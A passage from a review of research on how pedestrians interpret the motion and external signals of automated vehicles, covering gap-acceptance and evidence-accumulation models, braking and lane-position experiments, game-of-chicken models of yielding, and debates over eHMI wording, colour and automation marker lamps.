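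A standing car's motion gives no warning that it is about to start moving. Its speed is zero, so time to arrival is infinite and there is no looming. Yet if the car in the table stops 1.4 m short and then pulls away at a gentle 1.5 m/s², it reaches the pedestrian's path in 1.4 seconds, less time than the pedestrian needs to clear the lane. Turned front wheels or an indicator may show that a parked car is about to move, but when a car has stopped for a crossing, the pedestrian has only a fragile belief that it stopped for them. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues quote a participant who concluded, after the car accelerated into their path, that it had been stopping for some other reason.

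Sideways movement may be easier to notice than early braking. A car that moves half a metre across its lane while 30 m away shifts by about one degree in the pedestrian's view, around five times the difference in apparent size that a second of braking produced in the example. But its meaning is less certain, because a car moving away from the kerb may be making room to pass without stopping, while one moving towards it may be about to stop or park. A car has to brake to stop, but lane position signals intent only if people share or learn a convention, so experiments are needed to test how pedestrians interpret it.

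### Choosing a gap

The oldest models of pedestrian crossing treat it as a choice to accept or reject a gap in traffic that isn't going to stop. They estimate the probability of crossing from the length of the gap, the speed of the cars and sometimes the pedestrian's age. The decision depends on more than the time available to cross.

Tian and colleagues analysed 4,270 trials in which 60 people aged 19 to 34 could walk through a 2- to 5-second gap between two cars travelling at the same constant speed.

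| Gap | Crossed at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph | Crossings that ended after the car's arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 4% | 6% | 5% | 100% |
| 3 s | 24% | 26% | 28% | 80–91% |
| 4 s | 45% | 48% | 59% | 16–18% |
| 5 s | 69% | 75% | 83% | 1–3% |

At 30 mph a three-second gap puts the car 40 m away, almost exactly the worked example. About a quarter of people went, and most of them were still on the road when the car reached the crossing point. (The lane was much wider than the car, so this did not always mean a collision.)

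Neither time nor distance alone can explain whether people crossed. More people accepted the same time gap when the cars were faster. When the second car was about 45 m away, 28% crossed if it was travelling at 35 mph and 45% if it was travelling at 25 mph.

Looming explains both patterns. For a fixed time to arrival T, the distance is vT and the looming formula becomes W/(vT²), so a faster car looms less and seems less threatening. For a fixed distance, a faster car looms more. Tian and colleagues fitted a model in which the log-odds of crossing fall linearly with the logarithm of looming. It described the choices better than a model with time gap and speed as separate inputs, despite having one fewer parameter. They also fitted it to the percentages from an older French experiment, with similar success. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous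 Traffic* (2023) applies the same kind of visual cue to a steady stream of cars, where pedestrians choose among many gaps, and also models when they set off.

These models cover only cars that hold their speed. They leave out the case that matters most for signalling intent, in which the pedestrian has decided not to cross in the gap and is waiting to see whether the car will stop.

### Building up evidence

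*At the Zebra Crossing* splits the decision into whether the pedestrian can get across before the car arrives and whether the car is yielding. Evidence-accumulation models handle both with one mechanism. They assume that evidence for crossing builds up in the pedestrian's mind, with some random noise, until it reaches a threshold and the pedestrian goes. Because this takes time, the models predict when people cross as well as whether they do.

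Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, fitted such a model to 20 people in virtual-reality headsets, who pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Each faced six cars that held their speed and eight that braked from the start and stopped 4 m or 8 m away. In the model, the evidence at each moment depends on an adjusted time to arrival. It grows when this is above a critical value and shrinks when it is below. The adjusted time is the sum of four parts:

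- the ordinary time to arrival, d/v;
- a correction for distance, which is the difference between d/v and the time a car at 50 km/h would take from the same spot, multiplied by a fitted weight;
- a correction for braking, which is ad/v² multiplied by another fitted weight, and is zero for a car at constant speed;
- a fixed bonus if the car gives a signal.

The fitted weight for distance was 0.75, so people behaved as if they based three quarters of their judgement on how long a typical car would take to arrive from that distance, and one quarter on how long this car would take. The fitted weight for braking was 0.59.

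The model's best-known prediction is that when a car yields, people tend to cross either early, while it is still far off, or late, when it has almost stopped, and seldom in between. Early crossers are accepting an ordinary gap and would have crossed whether or not the car yielded. After that, time to arrival keeps falling even though the car is braking, so the evidence for crossing weakens until just before the car stops, when time to arrival rises sharply. With the fitted values, the braking car in the worked example counts against crossing from about 2 to about 5 seconds after it starts to brake, and it stops half a second later. These times are only illustrative, since Pekkanen and colleagues warn that several of the parameters can stand in for each other.

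Pedestrians may respond to braking itself, not only to its effect on time to arrival. Earlier crossings in front of a car that brakes harder don't establish this, because that car also stops sooner. When Pekkanen and colleagues removed the braking term, the model fitted clearly worse, and people crossed earlier than time to arrival alone would predict. They take this as evidence that pedestrians recognise an intention to yield. A result about drivers points the other way. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 publications that use these models in traffic, describes a study of drivers turning left across an oncoming car, in which acceleration was not kept as a model input.

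Pekkanen and colleagues then tested the model on 40 other people, who could walk freely in a simulator and faced different speeds and distances. They re-estimated only two parameters. For yielding cars without a signal, the predicted average crossing times were off by 0.44 seconds, about as much as for the original group. Three headlight flashes had about the same effect as 0.9 seconds of extra time to arrival. The model predicted that some pedestrians would cross at very short times to arrival, when almost no real ones did, and it used the same parameter values for everyone.

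In *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions*, Theisen, Schießl and Einhäuser (2024) used a model with two thresholds, one for crossing and one for waiting. According to Bontje and colleagues, 130 people watched videos online. Participants needed the least evidence to decide when the vehicle's time to arrival was medium. Which of the seven model variants fitted best depended on the statistical criterion.

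### Rival explanations

A pedestrian may not need to accumulate evidence, and may simply act when a visual cue passes a fixed level. Tian, Wei and Lyu (2025), in *Interacting with Yielding Vehicles*, propose that such a threshold decides which strategy a pedestrian uses in front of a yielding car. A review by Bontje and colleagues found seven publications that compared accumulation with a fixed threshold. Five favoured accumulation, one partly favoured it, and the paper by Tian, Wei and Lyu, the only one about pedestrians, favoured the threshold. That paper is weak evidence for either side because its accumulation model kept its old parameter values and was not refitted to the new data. Many of the reviewed publications also come from a small group of researchers, as 23 of the 28 share an author with the review.

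To study why people might weigh cues this way, Wang and colleagues had a simulated pedestrian learn by trial and error, with rewards for crossing safely, penalties for collisions and a small penalty for delay. With perfect sight, it crossed at once whenever the gap was long enough, and its average crossing times differed from those of the 20 people in the headset experiment by 2.9 seconds. With noisy sight and a dislike of looming, the difference shrank to 0.34 seconds, and the simulated pedestrian, like the real ones, was more willing to accept a gap in front of a faster car. This habit, which earlier researchers had considered a bias, may therefore be a sensible response to seeing distance imprecisely, though Wang and colleagues cannot fully explain why the speed effect emerges. Fitting the model to each person separately helped little, as two values shared by everyone did better once the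 measure of fit penalised extra parameters.

The same experiment suggests that people read low speed at close range as yielding. When a braking car started 2.3 seconds away, people crossed earlier if its initial speed was 25 km/h rather than 50 km/h. But the slower car also stopped sooner, after 3.4 seconds rather than 4.0, which may explain part of the difference.

### What counts as an interaction

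In nearly all these experiments, the car followed a course fixed in advance, whatever the pedestrian did. On a street, each reacts to the other. *Defining Interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) defines an interaction as a situation in which a space-sharing conflict appears to influence the behaviour of at least two of the road users involved. Such a conflict exists when an observer could reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future.

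On this definition, an interaction requires each side to influence the other, but not necessarily a look or gesture. A pedestrian who waits for a car whose driver never notices them is not interacting with that driver. According to Madigan and colleagues, the street observers in Leeds used a looser rule that required only a vehicle the pedestrian might have to deal with, so the observers' counts can include encounters in which the driver did nothing.

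Markkula and colleagues also separate what a movement achieves from what it signals. Braking slows the car, and braking earlier or harder than necessary can also be a signal to the pedestrian. Schmidt and colleagues found signs that people read motion in this way. In virtual reality, they showed 22 people three cars that all ended up at 15 km/h with 8 seconds to arrival. One had sped up from walking pace or less, one had slowed from 45 km/h, and one had kept a constant speed. The car that sped up surprised twice as many people as either of the others. Some of the surprised participants blamed its oddly slow start, so acceleration may not have been the only cause.

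### The game of chicken at the kerb

If pedestrians and vehicles each adjust to what they expect of the other, a vehicle's reputation matters as well as its motion. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) describes crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both want to avoid a crash. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the game. Going first scores 0, a delay scores −1 and a crash scores −100. Each cell lists the pedestrian's score first.

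| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle keeps going |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0, −1 | −100, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

A pedestrian does best to step out if the vehicle will yield and to wait if it will keep going. When they are unsure, stepping out is the better choice only if the chance that the vehicle keeps going is below 1 in 100, so they would wait even if drivers yielded 98 times in 100. If they know that a vehicle always yields, they can step out every time.

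Millard-Ball expects this to favour people on foot in cities and to slow automated vehicles so much that fewer people want them. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) model a pedestrian and a vehicle that approach each other step by step and choose at each step whether to slow down. Rational players in this model always keep some small chance that neither gives way, and a vehicle that removes this chance entirely loses out every time. Schmidt and colleagues likewise expect that yielding under all circumstances may stop being workable as automated vehicles become common. In these accounts the vehicle follows a fixed policy or a calculated strategy. Wang's (2026) doctoral thesis instead models the pedestrian and the vehicle as learners that adapt to each other, and yielding emerges from their encounters.

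The argument is weaker than it looks in the table, mainly because no vehicle can always yield. At 50 km/h, a car 12 m away can stop in time only by emergency braking, so stepping out late is dangerous however cautious the software is. Pedestrians also judge distance and speed so poorly that they may not know when they are stepping out late. This deterrent is weaker on slow streets, because at 30 km/h the same braking stops the car in 4.4 m, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act.

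Pedestrians must also know whether a vehicle is automated. If they can't tell automated vehicles from ordinary ones in mixed traffic, then with the payoffs above, waiting is the better choice when as few as two cars in a hundred won't yield. The automation marker lamp may therefore have a drawback, since by showing which vehicles are automated, it also shows which ones are safe to step in front of.

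The table leaves out other deterrents, such as fines, blame, embarrassment and some concern for the passengers. Camara and Fox have since suggested that milder discomfort, such as a vehicle coming unpleasantly close, could partly replace the risk of a crash as a deterrent. Deliberately designing vehicles to do this would be odd and hard to reconcile with reassuring pedestrians.

Zebra crossings partly test how people would treat a vehicle that always stops, because drivers there are already supposed to give way. In the study that Schwartz and Gronier summarise, only 2% of pedestrians stepped out without waiting for the vehicle to react. But vehicles failed to give way in about a third of cases, so the caution was justified, and the result is weak evidence of how people would act if vehicles never failed to stop. Better evidence has to come from people who meet driverless taxis every day and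 sometimes test them.

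## Experiments on how a vehicle brakes and positions itself

Experimenters can keep the street, the traffic rules and the waiting pedestrian the same and change only how a car moves. Some record when people start walking across a simulated road. Others show videos and ask people to hold down a key for as long as they would feel safe crossing, or to say what they think the car is doing.

### Braking early or late

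Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions*, compared early and late braking in a walk-in simulator, where images on the walls and floor surround the participant. Thirty adults stood beside a single lane while a car with no driver approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, starting 3 or 6 seconds away. The car braked from the start, held its speed for 1.5 or 3.4 seconds and then braked, or did not brake at all. When it braked, it always stopped 2.5 m from the participant, so late braking had to be more than twice as hard as early braking.

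When the car started 6 seconds away, people crossed near the beginning in 31 to 44 of the 60 trials in each condition, before the car had braked much. They did this about as often when the car never slowed. People who waited set off when the car was about 0.8 m further away if it braked early rather than late, and more of them started crossing before it had stopped.

The same participants then watched parts of these approaches and said whether the car was stopping or passing. They recognised yielding better when the car had braked early. In another virtual-reality study, Fuest and colleagues had people press a button once they understood what a car intended, and also concluded in *How Should an Automated Vehicle Communicate Its Intention to a Pedestrian?* that a yielding vehicle should slow early. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports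 that people saw late, abrupt braking as aggressive and trusted the vehicle less.

A car that brakes earlier takes longer to reach the same stopping point. If it brakes evenly, it takes twice as long as it would at its original speed, so starting to brake one second earlier delays the stop by one second. The early-braking cars in Leeds therefore stopped 1.5 or 3.4 seconds later than the late-braking ones. A pedestrian who waits for the car to stop loses that time too. Early braking saves time only if the pedestrian starts crossing while the car is still rolling, because the car may then be able to speed up again without stopping.

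### Braking gently or hard

Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, filmed a real car slowing from 50 km/h to a stop at the camera. It braked gently, braked hard, or began gently and finished hard. Twenty-three people in their twenties watched the videos and swiped up or down on a tablet as they became more or less willing to cross. The results here are from the half of the videos that had no external signal.

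One second after the car had stopped, people were still less willing to cross if it had braked hard than if it had braked gently. The gap was large, about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. Some of the smaller differences among the 27 comparisons may be due to chance, but this one is strong enough to remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

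In the last three seconds before stopping, the car that braked gently at first and hard at the end did worse than the one that braked gently throughout. In interviews, participants said it first seemed to be yielding but then kept up a fairly high speed, which made them doubt it. A car can therefore lose the benefit of slowing early if it delays the rest of its braking.

Studies differ on what counts as hard braking, so a recommendation to brake gently is unclear unless it gives a deceleration rate. *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions* (2023) calls 1.8 m/s² aggressive, while *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) uses 5 m/s² for an emergency stop. In the Leeds simulator, late braking reached 5.7 m/s², and some of the early braking, at 2.7 m/s², was also harder than the 1.8 m/s² described as aggressive in the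 2023 paper.

Braking also tips the front of a car downwards, and designers could exaggerate this pitch. Dietrich, Maruhn and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Communication of Automated Vehicles in Urban Scenarios*, combined three braking patterns with no pitch, normal pitch, increased pitch, or pitch that began before the braking. According to Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2021), in *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, people started crossing earlier when the car braked hard and early, but generally disliked every artificial kind of pitch because they expected it to match the braking.

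The Leeds researchers summarise the same study differently. They cite it and *Deceleration parameters and their applicability as informal communication signal* (Ackermann, Beggiato and colleagues, 2019) as showing that people understand a car sooner when it brakes early and lightly and pitches strongly. Both summaries favour early braking, but they disagree on how hard the car should brake and whether strong pitch helps.

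At higher speeds and longer distances, even firm braking may go unnoticed. After each virtual crossing, Schmidt and colleagues asked their 22 participants whether the car had been speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed. One car started 163 m away and slowed from 106 to 40 km/h over eight seconds, at about 2.3 m/s². Most participants said this car and the others in the faster group had kept a constant speed. Most judged correctly when the cars were closer and moving at 20 km/h or less.

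### Creeping, lurching and stopping short

People tend to take low speed as a sign of yielding, which misleads them when a slow car does not stop. In Leeds, nearly 90% of participants at first thought a car was giving way when it started 6 seconds away and held 25 km/h. When it started 3 seconds away, 65% thought so. They corrected themselves as the car came closer, but a pedestrian who acted on the first impression would step out in front of a car that was not stopping. An automated vehicle that creeps towards a crossing because of uncertainty in its software could cause the same mistake.

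Schmidt and colleagues deliberately made a car behave oddly. It stood 6 m away or rolled at less than walking pace, lurched forward to 3 km/h whenever the participant looked at it or neared the kerb, and then slowed again. Some participants thought it was trying to frighten them. Others, although nobody had mentioned a driver to them, thought that the driver had not seen them at first and had braked on noticing them. One of these reported "high trust" for that reason. Most participants crossed despite their unease, but the researchers had told them to behave as if they were in a hurry.

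How far from the line a car stops may also signal whether it is yielding. *What driving style makes pedestrians think a passing vehicle is driving automatically?* (Bazilinskyy, Sakuma and de Winter, 2021) cites observations that drivers stop close to the line to claim priority and well before it to let people cross. In the paper's own experiment, some participants objected when a car's front wheel reached the stop line, and one wrote that a pedestrian could not cross in front of it. The experiment did not vary stopping distance separately from other factors, so it gives no estimate of the effect of distance.

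Stopping farther back gives pedestrians more time if the car pulls off while they are crossing, even if nobody reads the distance as a message. Accelerating at 1.5 m/s², the car reaches the pedestrian's path in 1.8 seconds from 2.5 m away and in 3.3 seconds from 8 m. The longer time is enough for somebody who has just stepped out to get clear. Stopping at 8 m instead of 2.5 m delays the car by about a second and a half each time it sets off again.

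### Moving sideways in the lane

Sripada and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Fuest and colleagues, who asked drivers to show pedestrians through their driving that they would not stop. Most steered about half a metre farther from the pedestrian. Sripada and colleagues tested whether people would understand the same movement from an automated vehicle, and whether moving toward the pedestrian would show that the vehicle was yielding.

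In one online experiment, 1,104 people from 66 countries each watched 56 ten-second animations of a small car approaching at about 40 km/h with an empty driver's seat. The car stayed in the middle of its lane or shifted by 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 m, starting either 50 m or 30 m away. If it yielded, it began to brake at 30 m. For half of the participants, the car moved towards them when it was going to stop and away from them when it was not. The other half saw the reverse.

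When a yielding car moved towards people, more of them held down the key to show that they felt safe, and the share rose with the size of the shift. The gain was small. In the one second of braking that Sripada and colleagues analysed, an average of 36 to 38% held the key when the car shifted towards them. The best combination, an early 1.2 m shift with the turn indicator on, reached 42%. The correlation between the size of the shift and the share of people holding the key was 0.985, but it was calculated from four averages and measures how steadily the share rose, not how much. Shifts had little effect when the car was not going to stop.

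Only about 34% of people correctly explained the movement afterwards, even though the researchers had given a strong hint by asking after every video how well the car's behaviour showed whether it would stop. In a pilot with 630 people and no such question, 7% explained it correctly and 23% thought the car was reacting to a pedestrian. In the main study, 10% put the movement down to a technical fault or a problem with the driver. Telling people beforehand that the movement carried a message, without saying which direction meant what, made no significant difference.

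The largest shift would also not fit on many streets. The animated lane was 5 m wide, but a car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m on each side. In such a lane, a car would have to use the smaller shifts, which worked less well.

Participants found the turn indicator a natural sign of yielding, perhaps because drivers use it when they pull in to park. In the experiment, it gave no information about whether the car would stop. On a street, it could seriously mislead pedestrians if the car was turning. *What to rely on*, a video experiment with turning automated vehicles, found that pedestrians' decisions still depended mainly on how the car moved and how far away it was.

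### Driving like a person or exaggerating

Robotics researchers distinguish predictable movement, which matches what an observer expects, from legible movement, which lets an observer infer the goal early. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) traces the distinction to work by Dragan and colleagues. A car that slows as a careful driver would is predictable, while one that brakes early and much harder than necessary is meant to be legible but may puzzle people used to ordinary driving.

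Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested whether pedestrians want automated vehicles to drive like people. On a Nissan test track, 24 of the company's employees and interns stood in groups beside a road and rated each pass of a prototype that could steer and brake by itself. In the curves, the car replayed a recorded human drive, kept towards the centre of the road or lane, or followed a program written to imitate a human who slows for curves and cuts them. Participants thought a human was driving in 32 of 48 ratings of the replayed drive. They usually thought a machine was driving when the car followed the imitation program, partly because the steering seemed late.

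Participants liked the two centred, automated styles about as well as the replayed human drive. How much they liked a pass was only weakly correlated with whether they thought a person was driving (0.18). With 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest preference, and Nissan staff may be unusually comfortable with such cars. Participants only watched, so the experiment measured how pleasant the driving looked and did not test whether it helped anyone decide when to cross.

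In the braking part of the experiment, the car slowed from about 27 km/h. Participants disliked a sudden stop that began 15 m away, whoever they thought was driving. They also preferred a car that a person braked normally to one that slowed early and then crawled forward. In each case, they split almost evenly on whether the braking was human or automatic. Some attributed the late stop to a hurried driver, and others to a computer that had been slow to detect them.

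The costs are easier to compare on one example. Suppose that a car is travelling at 50 km/h, 60 m from the place where it will stop:

| Way of braking | Speed after 3 s | Hardest braking | Time until it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds its speed for 2 s, then brakes evenly | 39 km/h | 3.0 m/s² | 6.6 s |
| Brakes evenly from the start | 33 km/h | 1.6 m/s² | 8.6 s |
| Brakes hard to 15 km/h, rolls, then stops gently | 18 km/h | 3.0 m/s² | 12.7 s |

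Exaggerated braking makes the yield obvious soonest, but passengers feel braking as hard as in a late stop, and anyone behind is held up for about four seconds longer than with even braking. If the pedestrian steps out after 4 seconds and clears the lane at 6.5, the car is still 17 m from its stopping place and can drive on, recovering some of that time, but the whole delay remains if the pedestrian hesitates. Exaggerated steering also disturbs passengers, because moving 1.2 m sideways in two seconds accelerates them at up to about 1.9 m/s², nearly as hard as the stop that the Nissan staff disliked.

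Human-like driving is gentler on passengers and on the traffic behind, but its signals are weaker and people read them in different ways. Exaggerated movements can also fail, because people may take them for a fault or for a response to something else on the road. The evidence favours an ordinary yield that starts early and continues steadily, with only slight exaggeration. Some developers are trying more exaggeration. Researchers at Motional, a driverless-car company, drew on animated films for a virtual-reality study of how a car could show that it will yield, as Inside Autonomous Vehicles reports in *Exaggerated behavior may help make autonomous cars safer for pedestrians*.

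### Movement that answers the pedestrian

Most of these cars followed a fixed course, but work on indoor robots suggests that clear movement helps more when it responds to the other person. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) found that when people met a robot in a hallway, the encounter was smoother if the robot showed in advance which side it would pass on, and then kept to that side, than if it gave no such sign. However, people gave more consistently good ratings to a robot that kept adjusting to them, and some found the robot that kept to one side rigid. The finding may apply only partly to cars, because a car at a crossing mostly chooses whether to slow, rather than which side to pass on.

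Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested responsive movement with a real automated vehicle. Its software used the step-by-step game of chicken modelled by Fox, Camara and colleagues. Twenty-seven people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. While the vehicle and pedestrian were on course to arrive at the same time, the software chose randomly between full speed and half speed every half second, with probabilities taken from the game.

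People became more likely to give way as they approached, much as the model predicts. In the best fit, a collision was equivalent to only 3 seconds of lost time. The vehicle's software used a value of 100 seconds, and Soni and Fox would expect a real collision to be equivalent to millions of seconds. They suggest that participants were avoiding an uncomfortably close pass, or trusted the person aboard to stop the vehicle. Three emergency stops support the second explanation, because the people involved said they had been deliberately testing the person aboard.

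For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and participants had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them by a factor of about 3.5. Full and half speed therefore differed by 0.1 m/s, which pedestrians may barely have noticed. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contests, but the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after every crossing to keep the contests close, so that share does not measure how well the strategy worked. Soni and Fox did not test a vehicle that always yields, so their experiment does not show whether an occasional refusal to yield makes pedestrians more cautious.

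## What external signals are meant to add, and which the rules allow

Pedestrians learn least from a vehicle's motion when it has just begun to brake or is standing still. Designers have proposed external signals to help at these moments and to replace what pedestrians used to learn from the driver. These include light bands, words, artificial eyes, projected crossings and spoken messages. Sorting them by message is more useful than sorting them by hardware, because the same strip of lights can mean that a computer is driving or that the car is about to stop.

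### Four kinds of message

Schieben, Wilbrink and colleagues (2019), in *Designing the interaction of automated vehicles with other traffic participants*, identified what road users learn from each other today and grouped it into four kinds of information that an automated vehicle might have to supply. The table also lists what each kind could offer that a human driver cannot.

| Message | Driver cue it replaces | What a driver could not show | Example designs |
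| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The automated system is driving | The sight of somebody at the wheel | That the person in the driver's seat is not driving | A lamp that lights only in automated mode |
| What the vehicle will do next | A nod, or a flash of the headlights | A stop planned but not yet begun, the exact stopping point, or a countdown to moving off | A light bar on the front; lines projected on the road |
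| The vehicle has detected this person | Eye contact | Acknowledgement of several people at once, even in the dark | A strip of lights that follows each person; eyes on the front |
| The vehicle will coordinate with this person | A wave | A marked place on the road to cross | A projected zebra crossing; the word "Go"; speech |

The first message, that the vehicle is driving itself, is partly meant to stop pedestrians from relying on gestures from people on board. Schieben and colleagues mention what they call anecdotal evidence of near misses when people did this in trials of slow automated shuttles. A vehicle's shape can also show that it drives itself, as with Google's bubble-shaped test car or a shuttle that has no driver's seat. But residents of La Rochelle, who had lived with the shuttles for some months, complained that the front and back looked alike, so they could not tell which way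 a stationary one would set off.

Schieben and colleagues recommend always considering information about the vehicle's next manoeuvre. They leave the other three kinds of information to the designer's judgement, because a message that helps in a car park may be pointless at a traffic light.

A signal that a car has detected a pedestrian can mislead people if they take it as a promise to yield. An automated vehicle can detect somebody and still keep its right of way, just as a driver can look straight at a pedestrian and drive on. A light that follows a pedestrian along the side of the car therefore needs a second signal, or clear braking, to show that the car will yield. Eyes displayed on a car, like human eyes, can also look at only one person at a time.

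Cooperation also includes telling pedestrians when the vehicle will not give way. Schieben and colleagues asked 26 interviewees in Braunschweig and Leeds to imagine crossing in front of an automated vehicle that had priority, and some expected it to honk at them. Few designers have worked on this, but Tran and colleagues describe a General Motors patent in which the vehicle responds to deliberate obstruction by giving warnings, then changing its route, and finally calling the authorities.

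### Telling people to walk, or telling them the car is stopping

The dispute over wording is about two kinds of message. An intent message shows what the vehicle is doing or will do, such as "stopping". An instruction message tells the pedestrian what to do, such as "walk".

Instructions are attractive because they leave the pedestrian nothing to work out. The evidence on whether people do better with them is mixed and comes mostly from laboratory tests. *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) classified 70 designs, of which 29% included advice or instructions, but only seven relied on advice alone.

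"Walk" can be wrong even when the vehicle works perfectly. Suppose a car is stopping for a pedestrian who has the right of way, while another person at the same corner wants to cross a different arm of the junction against the traffic. Both see "walk", but it is wrong for the second person. It can also be wrong if a second car, which the first cannot control, is overtaking in the next lane. "Stopping" would be true in both situations. Dey and colleagues add that if a vehicle tells someone to cross and another car hits them, the maker of the first vehicle may share the blame. Most reviews of the field now favour intent messages, according to Tran and colleagues, although individual experiments sometimes find that pedestrians prefer instructions.

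Switching to intent messages helps less than it seems to because, as Dey and colleagues point out, a pedestrian can read a vehicle's announcement that it is yielding as a request to cross. A person waiting at the kerb who sees "stopping" will probably go, and may check the next lane no more carefully than if the sign had read "walk". Unless people learn that the message applies to only one vehicle, the wording protects the manufacturer better than the pedestrian.

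A signal could avoid some of this by making clear whom it addresses, but that is hard to do for many people at once. Of the 70 designs, 47 broadcast one message to everybody in view, and only nine made it clear to a particular person whether it was safe to go. Phones, wearable devices and smart roads could give each person a separate message, but phones and wearables work only for people who carry them, and smart roads need new infrastructure.

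### Words or lights

People who can read the language need no training to understand text, but it is no use to young children and little use to many visitors. It must also be legible from a distance. Someone with normal eyesight can just make out letters about 6 cm high at 40 m. Comfortable reading needs letters two or three times that size, which leaves room for only a single word, not a sentence, across the front of a car. Symbols such as a walking figure avoid the language problem, but they still need to be large and their meaning may differ between countries.

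Abstract lights are visible from farther away, and they fit on existing cars. They were the most common choice in Dey and colleagues' collection of 70 designs, where 48 used abstract light or displays, 20 used symbols, 16 used text and 10 used human features such as eyes or a smile. Some designs combined several of these. But pedestrians have to learn what a sweeping band of light means, and each manufacturer could choose a different pattern.

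Cars have gained new external signals before. The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* (2025) describes an American patent of 1909 for lights shaped like hands, because people at the time understood hand signals. Some brake lamps of the 1910s had the word STOP on the lens, and others switched between SLOW and STOP. SAE found in 1937 that flashing made indicators easier to notice, but flashing lamps became almost universal on new cars only around 1965.

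This history suggests that abstract lights can eventually prevail, but that it takes decades and shared rules. Turn indicators are easier to learn than a yielding signal would be, though, because the car turns seconds later and confirms what the light meant. A pedestrian can learn a yielding signal in the same way only if it nearly always precedes a stop.

### Why cyan

Dey and colleagues list red, yellow, amber, green, white and two shades of blue as colours that a new signal should avoid because existing lighting standards already assign them other uses. That leaves cyan, also called turquoise or blue-green, as the obvious choice. But of the 59 designs whose colours they could identify, 37% used white, 30% green and 29% cyan. Of all 70 designs, 25 complied with the colour rules, 25 broke them, and most of the rest were described too vaguely to judge.

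A green yielding signal on a car doesn't make clear who should go, although green is an appealing choice because it means "go" at traffic lights. A pedestrian may take it as permission to cross, or may think of it as the car's own light and conclude that the car is going.

Cyan avoids that ambiguity only if people see it as a separate colour. The green of traffic lights is already slightly blue, to help colour-blind drivers tell it from red, so people could easily mistake a small turquoise lamp for green at dusk. That mistake would be dangerous with an automation marker lamp, which is lit whether or not the car is going to stop. Researchers have given this question little attention. Only 16 of the 620 publications that Tran and colleagues coded examined colour.

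### Where the signal goes and when it comes on

The windscreen was the most common place for a signal in Dey and colleagues' collection, with 20 designs, ahead of the bumper (12), the roof (11) and the grille (11). This makes some sense because pedestrians' eyes move to the windscreen as a slowing car comes near. But a display there can block the view out for the people inside and for cameras mounted behind the glass. Roof lamps are visible above a queue of traffic. Somebody stepping out beside the car cannot see a signal that is only on the front. Eight designs used the sides and five used the rear.

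Twelve designs project the message onto the road, where the pedestrian is about to walk. Dey and colleagues doubt that a projection would stay clear in bright daylight or on a road covered in mud, water or snow, and nobody had tested most of these ideas in such conditions.

Timing matters at least as much as appearance, yet none of the designs specified what would trigger a change from one signal to another or how the change would relate to visible braking. Because the first second of ordinary braking is barely visible from the kerb, a lamp that lights as braking begins could give a pedestrian a second or more of extra notice. Lighting it before the brakes act would give more notice but also leave more time for the vehicle's plan to change, for example if a cyclist swerves or the system revises its estimate of where the pedestrian is heading.

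Switching the signal off, or changing it, before the car moves away may be more useful, because a stationary car gives no other warning that it is about to move. A car that stops 2.5 m away can reach the pedestrian's path 1.8 seconds after it pulls off. If the warning starts two seconds before the car moves, someone who has just stepped out has 3.8 seconds, which is enough to clear the lane. The car must then wait two seconds each time it has stopped for somebody, unless the software can start the warning while the last person is still crossing. Twenty of the 70 designs signalled that the vehicle was about to drive, but only two showed how much time remained to cross.

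### Whether to mark a vehicle as automated

An automation marker lamp carries the simplest message of the four, and people disagree about whether vehicles should show it at all.

A lamp showing that a vehicle is driving itself would explain behaviour that otherwise looks alarming, such as the person in the driver's seat sleeping or reading a newspaper, which unsettled pedestrians in Wizard-of-Oz trials. It could also explain odd driving. Schieben and colleagues cite a study by Brown and Laurier, who watched public videos of cars with driver assistance and found that the cars' reactions confused other drivers. Police officers and ambulance crews also have reasons to want to know who is in control of a vehicle. A proposal to the United Nations, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), bases its argument on public acceptance, law enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles.

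It is less clear that knowing a vehicle is automated helps a pedestrian to cross. In a British driving simulator, drivers behaved the same towards automated cars as towards ordinary ones, whether the automated cars had conspicuous roof equipment or discreet sensors, and they said they went by gaps and safety. In an American trial with a hidden driver, most pedestrians crossed normally in front of a car that seemed to have nobody at the wheel. Twenty-nine cyclists interviewed by Hagenzieker and colleagues thought an automated car was less likely than a human driver to detect them, so a lamp marking a car as automated might make some people more cautious. In Millard-Ball's game-of-chicken model, pedestrians instead learn to step out in front of any vehicle they know to be cautious. Both could happen, with people more cautious at first and bolder as they get used to the vehicles.

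In an industry position paper of April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers also raise safety, security and implementation concerns and do not ask for a mandatory lamp. One likely worry is that a lamp would make the vehicles easier to identify for people who want to obstruct or harass them.

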